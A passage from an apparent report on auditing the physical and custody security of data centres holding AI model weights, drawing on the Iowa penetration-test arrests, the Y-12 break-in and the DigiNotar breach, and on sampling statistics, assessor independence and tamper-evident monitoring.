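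The letter was genuine, but the courts did not control the building. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) summarises a hearing held three weeks after the arrests. The sheriff's office was responsible for the courthouse's security, other county offices shared the building, and nobody had told the county about the test. Coalfire had drafted the contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it. Tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. needed the courts' approval, and court officials did not know of any request for approval. Court officials had told Coalfire in 2015 that they did not control the courthouses, but may not have repeated this in 2019.

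Coalfire's chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity that the client had not wanted the company to alert local police and had not alerted them itself. Another professional tester blamed poor planning and contract management by the testing company. Associated Press (2019) reported that an outside law firm found ambiguous contract language and poor supervision but no deception. Iowa's chief justice responded by banning physical break-ins and out-of-hours entry by testers. He also required legal review of contracts and consultation with local officials.

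The testers had entered two other buildings unnoticed, including the one that houses the state's supreme court, and banning such tests did not fix the weaknesses that let them in.

The dispute lasted more than six years. Diaz (2026) announced in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the defendants would pay the two testers $600,000. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), the sheriff had insisted that only he could authorise such work. The settlement did not resolve whether he was right, and the testers should have had written confirmation of who could authorise the test before they went in.

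Control of a colocation building is similarly divided, so the developer can authorise a test of its own racks but not of the operator's reception. The letter for the example site therefore needs signatures from the developer, the operator and the guard company, and from the landlord if the operator leases the building. It should state the dates and hours, the areas in scope, and what the testers may and may not do. At least two signatories agree to answer their phones throughout the test, and the controller rings them before it starts.

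Guards who catch a tester should confirm the tester's authorisation letter by calling a number that the control room already has, because a real thief could carry a forged letter with an accomplice's number on it.

### Safety and when to stop

At the Iowa hearing, another county's sheriff said that deputies answering an alarm would normally go inside to secure the building because a crime might be in progress. Such a response puts testers in danger, so a senior police officer should know about the test in advance, even if the officers on patrol do not. The testers carry no weapons, never run from a guard, and identify themselves as soon as anyone tries to detain them.

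The testers should target a marked dummy drive in a rack that holds no weights, and they should not touch live servers. That way, a successful attempt neither creates another copy of the weights nor interrupts the service.

The controller stops the test if:

- anyone draws a weapon, gets hurt or becomes badly distressed
- police are on their way without knowing that it is a test
- a fire alarm or another unrelated alarm sounds
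- the testers leave the agreed area
- the phone link to the testers or the signatories fails
- the agreed time runs out

Guards who have just learned of a test may assume that the next alarm is part of it too, even if a real intruder set it off. When the test ends, the controller tells the control room that no testers remain on site, and the guards treat every later alarm as real.

### Deciding what counts as success

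Suppose that testers make ten attempts at the example site. The success rate depends entirely on where the assessor draws the line.

| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Success rate if this stage counts |
|---|---|---|
| Past reception | 6 | 60% |
| Into the hall | 2 | 20% |
| To the marked rack | 1 | 10% |
| Out of the building with the dummy drive | 0 | 0% |

A developer that counts an intrusion as successful only if the testers complete the last stage could truthfully report that ten out of ten intrusions failed, even if the testers got through the earlier stages. The assessor should define success before the first attempt and still report the result of every stage, because a state might complete the last stage where the testers did not.

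The test also needs a separate definition of "undetected". At 16 of the medical facilities, GAO's investigators also tried to enter nonpublic areas such as staff offices and storage rooms. They got in at eight, and locked doors kept them out at five. At two, staff questioned them only after they had entered. If any detection counted as a success for the site, those two facilities would pass even though the investigators were already inside.

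Detecting a thief protects the weights only if someone arrives before the thief finishes. Suppose a tester reaches the rack 12 minutes after entering, a guard notices something wrong at 20 minutes, and a colleague gets to the rack at 30. Although the site detected the intrusion, the tester had 18 uninterrupted minutes at the rack, enough to copy 1.08 TB at one gigabyte per second, or about half the example model. For each attempt, the assessor should therefore record when the tester reached the rack, when someone noticed, and when someone intervened.

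### Writing down what happened

Poor records can limit what a testing programme learns, as FPS's database shows. GAO excluded 41 of the database's 529 tests. Some of these entries did not describe a covert test with a prohibited item, others did not support the stated outcome, and the rest had too little detail to tell. FPS also recorded similar outcomes of similar tests as "pass" in some entries and "fail" in others.

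The recorded causes of failure were even less useful. The Federal Protective Service (FPS) gave "human factor" as the cause in more than 80% of the 488 usable cases, but in several of these the written account suggested a more specific cause, such as faulty equipment or a secondary search done improperly. Guards who failed similar tests also received different training, some of it unrelated to the mistake. FPS officials could not use their new tracking system to identify the guards on duty during the Government Accountability Office's tests.

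An assessor can use a one-page form to record each simulated intrusion, including the time, the door, the staff on duty, what the tester did, the result at each stage and the evidence for it. Two people score each attempt separately, using written definitions, and then compare their answers. The cause given for a failure has to be something the site can change, such as "the visitor list was not at the desk after 18:00" rather than "the guard was careless".

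### What ten failed intrusions prove

Now suppose that all ten attempts fail at reception. If p is the true chance that an attempt succeeds, the formula used earlier for clean samples gives:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

If all ten simulated intrusions fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. RAND notes that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises if an attacker tries many times. At a 26% success rate, an attacker who made three independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting in at least once.

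If ten attempted intrusions all fail, testers can rule out a success rate above 26% with 95% confidence, but only if the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions. If one team makes all ten in a fortnight, the guards will be on alert after the first, and the other nine will reveal little about security on an ordinary night. Spreading the attempts over a year helps, but ruling out a success rate above 5% would take 59 attempts, all of them failures. At more than one attempt a week, the staff would come to treat every stranger as a tester.

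Testers can fairly reply that they are not trying to estimate a success rate. One successful intrusion proves that a way in exists. If one of ten attempts succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%, but the developer can close the route without knowing the rate.

A single successful intrusion is enough to show that a site has a weakness, as long as the success did not depend on the test itself. For example, a guard may have stepped aside because he recognised the assessor, and would have stopped anyone else. Ten attempts at different doors and hours, with different cover stories, are more likely to find a weakness than the same attempt made ten times. They are a poor basis for calculating a success rate, since no two are alike, but that rate is not very informative anyway. If all ten fail, the result shows only that these testers found no way in, and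 other intruders might still find one.

### Can commercial testers stand in for a state?

The 26% applies only to attackers like the testers. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, a budget of up to $1 billion, and infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. Four commercial testers working for three weeks put in 12 person-weeks, while 1,000 people working for two years would put in 104,000, nearly 9,000 times as much.

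Commercial testers could not fully imitate a state attack even with more effort. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, and testers cannot copy methods that nobody outside an intelligence agency has heard of. Testers also have to obey the law, so they can't bribe a technician or threaten his family. Nor can they imitate a government that orders the operator to let its agents in. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services carry out operations at home.

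Giving the testers what a state could have obtained can close part of the gap. Both companies could agree to supply the floor plan, a valid badge and a member of staff to act as an accomplice. The test then starts inside the hall and shows whether the second person present, the rack alarms and the guards would detect the intrusion. This is probably the best use of a commercial team at a site that aims for SL4 or SL5, but it doesn't cover methods the testers don't know. A government team might know some of them, but an intelligence agency has good reasons not to demonstrate them to the guards at a commercial data centre.

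If a commercial team reaches the rack, a state could too, so a single success should be enough to fail a site that claims SL5. Repeated failures by a skilled team with inside help are reasonable evidence in favour of a site that claims SL3, where the attackers are criminal groups and disgruntled employees. They should count for almost nothing at SL5, because a state could succeed where a commercial team fails.

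## Interviews, assessor judgement and the written conclusion

Logs and badge tests don't show what staff do when nobody records it. A guard may know which door people prop open in summer, and a technician may know which steps get skipped when a repair is late. The assessor has to interview them and decide how much weight to give their answers alongside the other evidence.

### Asking about the last time

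Assessors can ask a guard what happened the last time the badge reader failed, instead of what he does when it fails. This prompts him to describe a real event, which they can then look up, rather than recite the procedure.

| Question | Possible answer | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| What happened the last time the reader at door 2 failed? | We wedged the door open for about an hour | Door-held-open alarms, repair ticket, video |
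| What did the last vendor you escorted do? | He swapped two drives on Tuesday | Visitor record, escort's own badge entries, drive register |
| Whom did you last turn away? | I can't remember turning anyone away | Refused badges, reception's reports of anomalies |
| When did someone last ask you to hurry a job? | In June, before a model launch | Work orders, approvals dated after the work |

If the log shows door 2 held open for 55 minutes on the day the technician remembers, two sources support the finding. If the log shows nothing, either he has the wrong day or the alarm doesn't work. The assessor can test the alarm by holding the door open.

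An admission usually deserves more weight than a reassurance, because a guard who says he props the door open has little to gain by saying so. He may still have a grievance against his employer, so the assessor checks admissions too. When no record exists but two people separately describe the same habit with matching details, it seems fair to record an exception.

The assessor should talk to guards, technicians and cleaners before their managers, so that the managers' account of how the site works doesn't shape the questions. Interviewing staff separately and back to back gives them little chance to compare answers. Group interviews work for questions about how two companies hand over a task, but few guards will describe a shortcut in front of the colleague who taught it to them.

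Before each interview, the assessor explains what will stay confidential. The report can leave out names, but if only one guard works on Sunday nights, everyone will know who described that shift. The assessor also has to warn interviewees that if they disclose a deliberate breach, it cannot stay confidential.

### What only an interview reveals

In July 2012, intruders reached a uranium store at Y-12, the Tennessee plant where guards had seen an exercise plan nine years earlier. Guards heard the intruders hammering on the outside wall and took them for maintenance workers. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports the guards' explanation that workers often turned up outside the building without warning, even in the dark.

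The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the plant, questioned this account. The investigators went back to the office that supervises shifts, which confirmed that roofers and others worked early in the morning but said that the guard company took part in approving such work. Under either version, the guards on duty did not know who was supposed to be outside. The investigators reported both versions and said they could not reconcile them. An assessor who cannot reconcile two accounts should also report both and say so.

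The guards also said that nobody told them about broken equipment when they started a shift. They often found out only when they tried to use a camera to check an alarm. A maintenance list would have shown which cameras were broken, but not that the guards had never seen the list.

Managers' answers need the same checking. A senior contractor official at Y-12 said that the site repaired critical equipment within five to ten days. The investigators found no rule to support this, and he later acknowledged that the site treated its repair times as a goal.

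### How preparation spoils the answers

If 30% of the guards at the example site know about a propped door and half of those would admit it in private, each private interview has a 15% chance of revealing it, and 12 have an 86% chance (1 − 0.85¹²). If a manager sits in and only one in ten of those who know will speak up, the chance over 12 interviews falls to 31% (1 − 0.97¹²). These percentages are invented, but they show how a manager's presence can undo the benefit of extra interviews.

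Staff can bring a colleague or union representative of their choice to the interview for support. The assessor should choose which events to ask about from the records that morning, so that nobody can prepare answers.

A month after the break-in at Y-12, guards there received prepared answers to a test that federal inspectors had come to give them. Late on 29 August, an inspector found a copy of the next day's test in the patrol car of the guard official escorting him. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) traced how it got there. The inspectors had emailed the encrypted test to the plant's contractor and the local federal office so they could check its accuracy. The contractor forwarded it to the guard company, where an officer described it at a daily meeting as a set of job knowledge questions and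 sent it to the shift captains. They passed it to the guards with the answers.

The guard company's staff all testified that nobody had meant to cheat. The investigators had no direct evidence against this but found it hard to believe, partly because the document's heading identified it as a test. Unanimous testimony is weak evidence when the witnesses share the same interest and have had time to talk to each other.

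One officer's email warned that guards should not "have these in hand during an audit". The guard company later handed over two copies of the email, one of them without that phrase. The officer said he had edited a copy, decided not to use it, and then printed it by mistake. The investigators could not tell whether that was true, and the company dismissed him. An assessor can avoid this problem by taking emails from the mail server instead of asking the sender for a copy.

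The inspectors had shared the test because federal staff at the site often lacked the knowledge to review it. The guards' employer therefore commented on a test of its own performance. An assessor with the same problem could ask a guard supervisor from another company's site to review the questions.

### Where judgement decides the outcome

Two assessors can agree on every fact and still reach different conclusions. At the example site, four decisions matter most.

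| Decision | Lenient choice | Strict choice |
|---|---|---|
| What to sample | Video from ordinary weekdays | Video from nights, holidays and shift changes as well |
| What counts as an exception | Only the contractor who left in May | All six people whose access was wrong |
| Whether a compensating control suffices | A guard's hourly visit makes up for a broken camera | It does not, because a theft takes minutes |
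| How severe a finding is | Low, since nobody used the contractor's badge after May | High, since he could have entered at any time |

The lenient assessor would report one exception among the 120 authorisations (0.8%) and the strict assessor six (5%), and both could defend their figure. The best protection against bias is to decide these points in writing before seeing the results, because an assessor who already knows that a strict reading will fail the client has a reason to prefer the lenient one.

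A compensating control replaces one that is missing or broken. It should detect or stop the same act, in the same place and at the same hours, and leave a record. It also needs an end date and approval from someone other than the person who saves money by delaying the repair. If a door camera is broken, an hourly patrol is not an adequate substitute because a thief can remove a drive in two minutes, but a guard posted at the door until the camera is repaired may be.

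Severity is easier to grade consistently if it depends on what would still stop a thief:

- A finding is critical if a thief could use it to reach readable weights or their keys without any other control failing.
- It is serious if one other control would have to fail.
- It is minor if several would, or if the fault affects only the paperwork.

By this rule, the contractor's active badge is a serious finding if the racks are locked and a critical one if technicians leave them open. Because the grade depends on the other findings, the assessor should set it last.

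### How often assessors disagree

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, arranged for pairs of food-safety inspectors in the Seattle area to visit the same premises together and write up their findings separately. He reported in 2017 that the two inspectors disagreed 60% of the time. A kitchen is very different from a data hall, but inspectors of both have to match what they see to a written rule.

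Automated checks can be inconsistent too. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other industries enforce security rules, describes tests of the scanners used to check companies that handle payment cards. Some scanners did not consistently detect known weaknesses, and companies with serious unresolved problems received certificates.

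An audit team can measure its own disagreement. Two assessors might grade the same 40 requirements separately and agree on 32, or 80%. If each marked 30 of them as satisfied, they would have agreed on many by luck:

Agreement expected by chance = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. This pair's kappa of 0.47 is just under halfway between the two. They should discuss the eight requirements they disagreed about, make the wording more precise and keep both original grades on file. Even high agreement wouldn't show that they are right, because two assessors with the same training may overlook the same thing.

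### Who pays the assessor

A developer that pays for its own audit can hire someone else next year, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories in global supply chains. They reported in 2016 that auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. Auditors who had visited the factory before also recorded fewer. The payment result could partly reflect differences between the factories, since the researchers did not decide who paid.

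An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives stronger evidence. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, and had the auditors paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other people repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The researchers reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid.

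Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors that could withdraw their accreditation. Until such a body exists, the developer at the example site could pay a fixed fee into an account held by a third party before the work begins. Its insurer or a major customer could choose the assessor. A second firm could repeat a random tenth of the checks, so that the assessor knows someone may notice a lenient grade.

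### What the checks at Y-12 missed

Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year. Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences, reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium and defaced its walls. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, the guards did not see the activists until they had cut through all three fences.

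The alarms worked. A guard inside the building responded by looking through a movable camera, though site rules allowed this only if the camera was locked in position. The camera showed the intruders, but he did not notice them. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. The first guard to drive to the scene noticed the intruders only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

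The site's quarterly reports, which relied on the contractors' own assessments, had described its equipment and guards as performing well, and the NNSA had given the contractors high ratings based on those reports. In May, a federal review had also found that the alarm system was highly likely to detect intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this, but pointed out that the review covered only the alarm system. It therefore did not show whether guards would respond properly to an alarm.

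A fixed camera covering the place where the intruders got into Y-12 had been out of order for about six months. Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant", which allowed repairs to wait, while another nuclear weapons plant, Pantex in Texas, classed them as "critical". When staff at Y-12 tested equipment, they checked only that it was sending a signal, not that all its features worked. One feature that would probably have revealed the intruders at once had failed, and nobody knew when.

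Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody assessed the faults' combined effect. If an alarm, a camera and a patrol each independently miss 10% of intruders, all three miss one intruder in 1,000. With the camera broken and the patrol cancelled, the alarm alone misses one in ten. Each fault looks tolerable on its own, but together they make an intruder 100 times more likely to go undetected.

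Repairs were slower because one contractor ran the security equipment and another supplied the guards. Federal officials said they could not order a repair if the contractor had reported the fault and put a compensating measure in place. These measures could become permanent because repairs cost money.

On arrival at a data hall, the assessor should ask for the list of broken equipment and mark every fault on the floor plan. If two faults lie on the same route to the racks, the assessor should record a finding, even if each fault has an approved workaround.

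### What the certificate at DigiNotar did not cover

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Anyone who could issue false certificates in its name could impersonate other websites. In November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system for issuing certificates met two European standards. The certification was valid for three years, subject to yearly audits.

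An intruder entered the company's network seven months later, on 17 June 2011. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, describes how the intruder reached the certificate-issuing servers over the network on 1 July, without going near the physically highly secured room that housed them and the HSM holding the signing keys. DShield's *DigiNotar audit* notes that the room even had protection against leaking electronic signals.

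DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, but many firewall exceptions let traffic pass between segments. The intruder connected through machines he had already taken over and reached servers that had no direct connection to the internet.

The intruder at DigiNotar could use a key without removing it from the HSM if he controlled a server while the key was active. Staff activated keys with smartcards, but DigiNotar could not provide records of when anyone had used the cards, except for a report that one had stayed in a vault throughout. The investigators found signs that some keys had been active, because servers were automatically producing lists that only an active key could sign. Physical security auditors should have caught the missing card records. They could also have asked what the HSM would do while no custodian was in the room.

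The intruder issued his first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic test that compared the certificates issued with office records. The company revoked the false certificates it found but missed one for Google's websites. Attackers used that certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities about the attack, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

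Fox-IT investigated the intrusion at DigiNotar, which was bankrupt by 20 September. It identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure there were no more. The intruder had tampered with the logs, most of which were on servers he had taken over. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore did not treat a clean log as evidence that nothing had happened.

The certificate from PricewaterhouseCoopers was valid throughout the attack and may have been accurate about what it covered. A company can have a sound management system, with procedures that staff usually follow, and still have a firewall that lets an attacker through. The certificate does not show how closely the auditors examined the firewall or the card records, so it would be unfair to call them careless. But customers could easily have read it as proof that nobody could misuse the signing keys.

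DigiNotar's failure should worry a developer more than the one at Y-12. DigiNotar's server room probably did keep intruders out, and a purely physical audit might have passed it, but the attackers came in over the network. Servers that hold model weights also have to accept instructions over a network, so a physical security report should name whoever assessed the network or state that nobody did.

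### Who should accredit the site

Accreditation is the decision that a site may start holding protected material. Under ICD 705, a government official makes that decision, whereas the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves it to the company's own security chief.

Having the security chief accredit the site has practical advantages. The chief can act the same day and already knows the site's weaknesses, so no outsider has to learn them. Waiting for a government inspector could take longer than the six months the draft allows for a switch to SL5. However, the chief may have chosen the locks and set the guard budget. Refusing accreditation would then mean rejecting their own work, and it would delay a project on which their employer has spent billions.

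Mitch and colleagues compared the arrangements in several American industries.

| Who decides | Example | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulator | Nuclear power, high-risk chemical sites | Can inspect, penalise and set demanding rules for everyone | Costly for companies, and slow to update its rules |
| Government, after an outside assessment | Cloud services for federal agencies | Uses private assessors, and gives companies a commercial reason to comply | Delays, and covers only companies that want federal business |
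| Industry body | Payment cards | Knows the technology, and companies may feel more commitment to their own rules | May set lenient rules to keep members |

Having a regulator does not ensure thorough checks. In American health care, the number of investigators enforcing the data protection rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose. A government review in 2024 found that the audits were too narrow to assess properly how well health providers protected electronic records. Regulators of high-risk chemical sites had not updated their cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and their legal authority lapsed in 2023.

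Voluntary schemes have struggled as well. American electricity companies had an industry scheme for years, but some did not fully follow its standards. The industry body asked Congress for enforcement powers and received them in 2005. Companies now help write the standards, and the federal government approves and enforces them.

Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards to give AI developers the strongest security, at the highest cost to the industry. This is a judgement about designs that nobody has tried on AI. They could not establish which existing arrangement gives the best security, because little data on results is public.

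At SL3, an outside assessor and a decision by the developer's board seem sufficient, provided the security chief presents the evidence but does not make the decision. The case for government involvement is stronger at SL5, because intelligence agencies know attack methods that private assessors do not. But security failed at Y-12 despite federal oversight, so the accreditor also needs the skill to question the site's answers and the authority to order repairs. If a developer counts its own government among the threats, government accreditation also creates a risk, because the accrediting official learns how the site is protected.

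### Grading a finding

Ross and Pillitteri use "other than satisfied" for missing evidence as well as faults, so the report should state which applies. A finding that "the goods door opened for a cancelled badge" requires a repair, whereas a finding that "the operator would not release the door log" requires a discussion about the contract.

Each finding should give the requirement, the method, the number of items checked out of the total, and the date or period. For example:

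> We rated the review of access rights "other than satisfied". On 2 December 2026 we checked all 120 authorisations against staff records and approvals. Six were wrong, including one for a contractor who left in May and whose badge still opened the hall. The door log shows no use of that badge after he left. We rated the severity of this finding as serious.

The dates matter because a badge test covers one day, while a check of the door log can cover a year. A heading such as "2026 audit" does not show this difference. Brundage and colleagues want findings to state the assumptions behind them and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. At the example site, a new badge system or another copy of the weights should cause the findings it affects to lapse.

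The developer and operator should see the draft and correct factual errors. They may point out, for example, that a guard was on sick leave, but they should not negotiate the severity of a finding. The assessor keeps a record of every comment and change so that later readers can see whether a finding was lowered from "critical" to "minor" after a meeting.

Reports should not combine the findings into a score. A data centre that meets 45 of 50 requirements would score 90%, but failing one of the other five might be enough to let a thief reach the weights.

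### What to publish

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The two investigations show that a redacted report can still be informative. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General published its account of the broken camera a month after the break-in, when the site had already repaired it, and gave managers further details privately. Prins (2011) published interim findings in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* six days after DigiNotar called in Fox-IT, leaving out some details for privacy or security reasons.

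| Safe to publish | Keep confidential |
|---|---|
| Assessor's name, who chose them and who paid | Names of custodians and guards |
| Criteria, period and exclusions | Floor plans, safe locations and camera positions |
| Number of items checked in each population | Patrol times and alarm response times |
| Number of findings at each level of severity | Details of any weakness the site has not fixed |

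Publishing the number of critical findings could draw attention to a weak site. The developer could delay the summary while it makes repairs, but the contract should limit the delay, perhaps to 90 days, so that slow repairs do not keep a bad result secret indefinitely. The assessor should confirm that the published summary agrees with the full report, since the developer could otherwise use redaction as a pretext for removing embarrassing findings.

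### Two conclusions for the example site

A sound conclusion for the example site might read as follows:

> We assessed physical access to one rented data hall, and the custody of its keys and drives, for the year to 30 November 2026. We used 50 requirements based on RAND's SL3 controls. The developer chose us and paid our fee. We cannot conclude that only authorised people could reach the weights and their keys. We graded 45 requirements "satisfied" and five "other than satisfied". Six of the 120 authorisations were wrong. Two visitor records named an escort who was on holiday. One metal key and one of the 40 drives removed from the racks are missing. One person could collect enough cards to unlock the hardware security module. We found no evidence that anyone copied the weights, but our work could not have ruled this out, because an approved person could have copied them without leaving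 an unusual record. Video was available only from 2 September. We did not examine the backup in the operator's other building, the security of the network or the vetting of staff, and we do not know whether anyone else has done so. These conclusions do not apply to any period after 30 November.

The developer's press office might prefer a shorter version:

> Independent auditors have confirmed that our data centre meets SL3, with 90% of controls satisfied and no unauthorised access to model weights in 2026.

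The assessor examined only one hall of the data centre. SL3 also includes network and staff controls that nobody tested here, and five of the requirements the assessor did test were not satisfied. "No unauthorised access" presents a lack of evidence of such access as a finding that none occurred, and the year was not over. A reader would also not learn that the developer chose and paid the "independent" auditors.

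Each error makes the site look safer, and most readers will see only the press release. The contract should therefore require the assessor's written approval for any public statement about the audit, and allow the assessor to publish a correction if the developer publishes a statement without that approval.

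## Evidence between visits

The assessor's conclusion about the example hall covers the year to 30 November. Technicians do about 900 jobs there a year, so a week later they will have done about 17 more. A contractor may have drilled a new cable hole, or the operator may have replaced a door controller. A yearly visit also tends to show the site at its best, because staff who know the date can lock the racks and repair broken cameras the week before.

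Arms inspectors have dealt with both problems for decades, and many proposals for monitoring AI data centres borrow their methods. These methods work better for missiles and chips than for files, because a thief can copy the weights without removing anything.

### Visits at short notice

Auditors who arrive unannounced find problems that a site could fix in a week but not in an hour, such as a propped door, an unescorted visitor or an engineer working alone.

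The INF Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a class of missiles, shows how to keep a site's operators from preparing for an inspection they expect. Inspectors flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site they wanted to see. The host country had nine hours to get them there, and within an hour of hearing the name it had to stop moving missiles out of the site.

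A developer with a dozen halls could agree to something similar. It would know that an assessor was coming, but not to which hall. Once the assessor named the hall, no drive, server or rubbish bin would leave until the assessor had checked it. Without that freeze, someone could carry a planted device out to a car within an hour.

Five visits a year by two assessors, with a day on site and a day's travel each time, would take 20 working days in total. Their main weakness is that each covers only one day, so even monthly visits would probably miss a device left in place for ten days. A receptionist can also phone colleagues to warn them that the assessors have arrived.

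*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated six ways of verifying how companies use AI chips. Ansari rated only on-site inspection as fully usable now, but noted that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues consider their highest assurance level, which includes short-notice inspections, not yet feasible. This does not necessarily contradict Ansari's rating, because that level also requires continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample hardware. Inspectors could start making surprise visits long before they could meet that standard.

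### Seals on the servers

A seal can show that someone has opened a container, but it doesn't keep anyone out. The IAEA has long used a coin-sized metal seal on a loop of wire. Technicians photograph the random marks inside each seal before issuing it. An inspector later cuts the seal off and sends it back, and staff compare the marks with the photograph. Newer electronic seals pass light through a loop of optical fibre and record the time of any break.

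At the example site, seals would go on server cases and unused ports. A dab of glitter varnish over a screw makes a cheap seal. The pattern is photographed, and an intruder who broke the seal would struggle to reproduce it.

Seals make sampling more effective because a broken seal stays broken. Suppose the hall has 400 sealed servers and the assessor inspects a random 40 each month. If an intruder opens one case to plant a device, the assessor has a 10% chance of selecting that server in the first month and a 72% chance of doing so within a year (1 − 0.9¹²). At three minutes a seal, the monthly check takes two hours. Sampling is far less useful against a quick theft, because the assessor might learn in August that someone opened a server in March.

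Technicians also have to break seals to make repairs. If a third of the 900 jobs involve opening a case, they will break 300 seals a year, and an intruder with a work order could break another. The site therefore has to guard its unused seals as carefully as its keys, and a second person should watch each seal replacement.

A skilled intruder may also be able to open a seal and close it again unnoticed. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied more than 200 kinds of seal and found ways to defeat all of them, mostly with simple tools. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for monitoring data centres whose owners the inspectors do not trust, therefore requires guards, access controls and inspection, so that seals are not the only defence against tampering.

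*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved engineering problems. Ansari argues that hardware need only show evidence of tampering, as with the IAEA's methods, and need not be impossible to open. This is reasonable for a treaty, where inspectors want to know whether a state has broken the rules, but it is a weaker standard for protecting weights, because evidence found after a theft does not get them back.

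### Cameras that report to someone else

IAEA cameras sit in sealed housings and add a cryptographic signature to each picture, so that inspectors can detect any alteration. At many sites, the cameras take pictures at intervals shorter than the time needed to move a container of nuclear fuel. A technician can pull a drive in a minute or two, so a data hall needs continuous video of its racks.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in data centres and installing cameras to check that none were removed. They judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. Detecting the removal of chips with cameras is easier than detecting someone copying a file.

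If the site streams its video and door log to an outside monitoring company, a copy of the footage will remain there even if the site's own staff delete theirs. The company would also notice within seconds if someone switched off a camera.

The link that carries the camera footage could be used to steal the weights. Twenty cameras that each send two megabits per second need a link that carries five megabytes per second. Anyone who connected a server to that link could send out the 2.1 TB model in about five days. The cameras therefore need a network with no connection to the servers, and the assessor has to trace its cables to confirm this.

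A safer option is to keep the video in a sealed recorder on site and send out only hashes. One 32-byte hash per camera per minute comes to less than a megabyte a day, and sending the weights out at that rate would take more than 6,000 years. The outside company could still detect a missing hash, and the assessor could check the video against the hashes at the next visit, but nobody outside could watch a theft in progress. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that likewise keeps confidential data inside the monitored site, even when the data is encrypted.

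False alarms are the main ongoing burden. If each of the 20 cameras fails once a month, someone has to explain 240 gaps a year. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on monitoring AI treaties, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation. It recommends agreeing in advance on steps for determining whether a fault was an error or malicious. At the example site, a guard could go to the rack at once, and the assessor could then review footage from neighbouring cameras. The guard has to go every time, because a thief could cause harmless faults for weeks until people stopped responding.

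### Publishing hashes of the door log

The nightly hashes described earlier reveal changes to a log only if someone other than the operator keeps copies of the hashes. If the operator publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, and the operator cannot give one hash to the assessor and a different one to the developer.

In a shared building, the operator also has to protect other tenants' records, which it can do with a Merkle tree. Software hashes each log entry, then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash is left, which the operator publishes. To prove that an entry was in the log, the operator supplies that entry and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For a day's log of 5,000 door events, 13 neighbouring hashes are enough. The assessor recalculates the final hash from the entry and these hashes and checks that it matches the published one, without seeing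 any other entry.

Each entry needs a random number added before hashing. Otherwise, an outsider could work out its contents by using a laptop to quickly try every combination, because 120 badges, five doors and 86,400 seconds in a day allow only about 52 million.

Engineers at Google designed public logs of this kind for website certificates after attacks such as the one on DigiNotar. Website owners can search those logs for certificates they never ordered. Nobody outside a data centre can spot a false entry in its door log in the same way, but publishing the hashes is still worth doing because it costs almost nothing.

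### Assessors who stay on site

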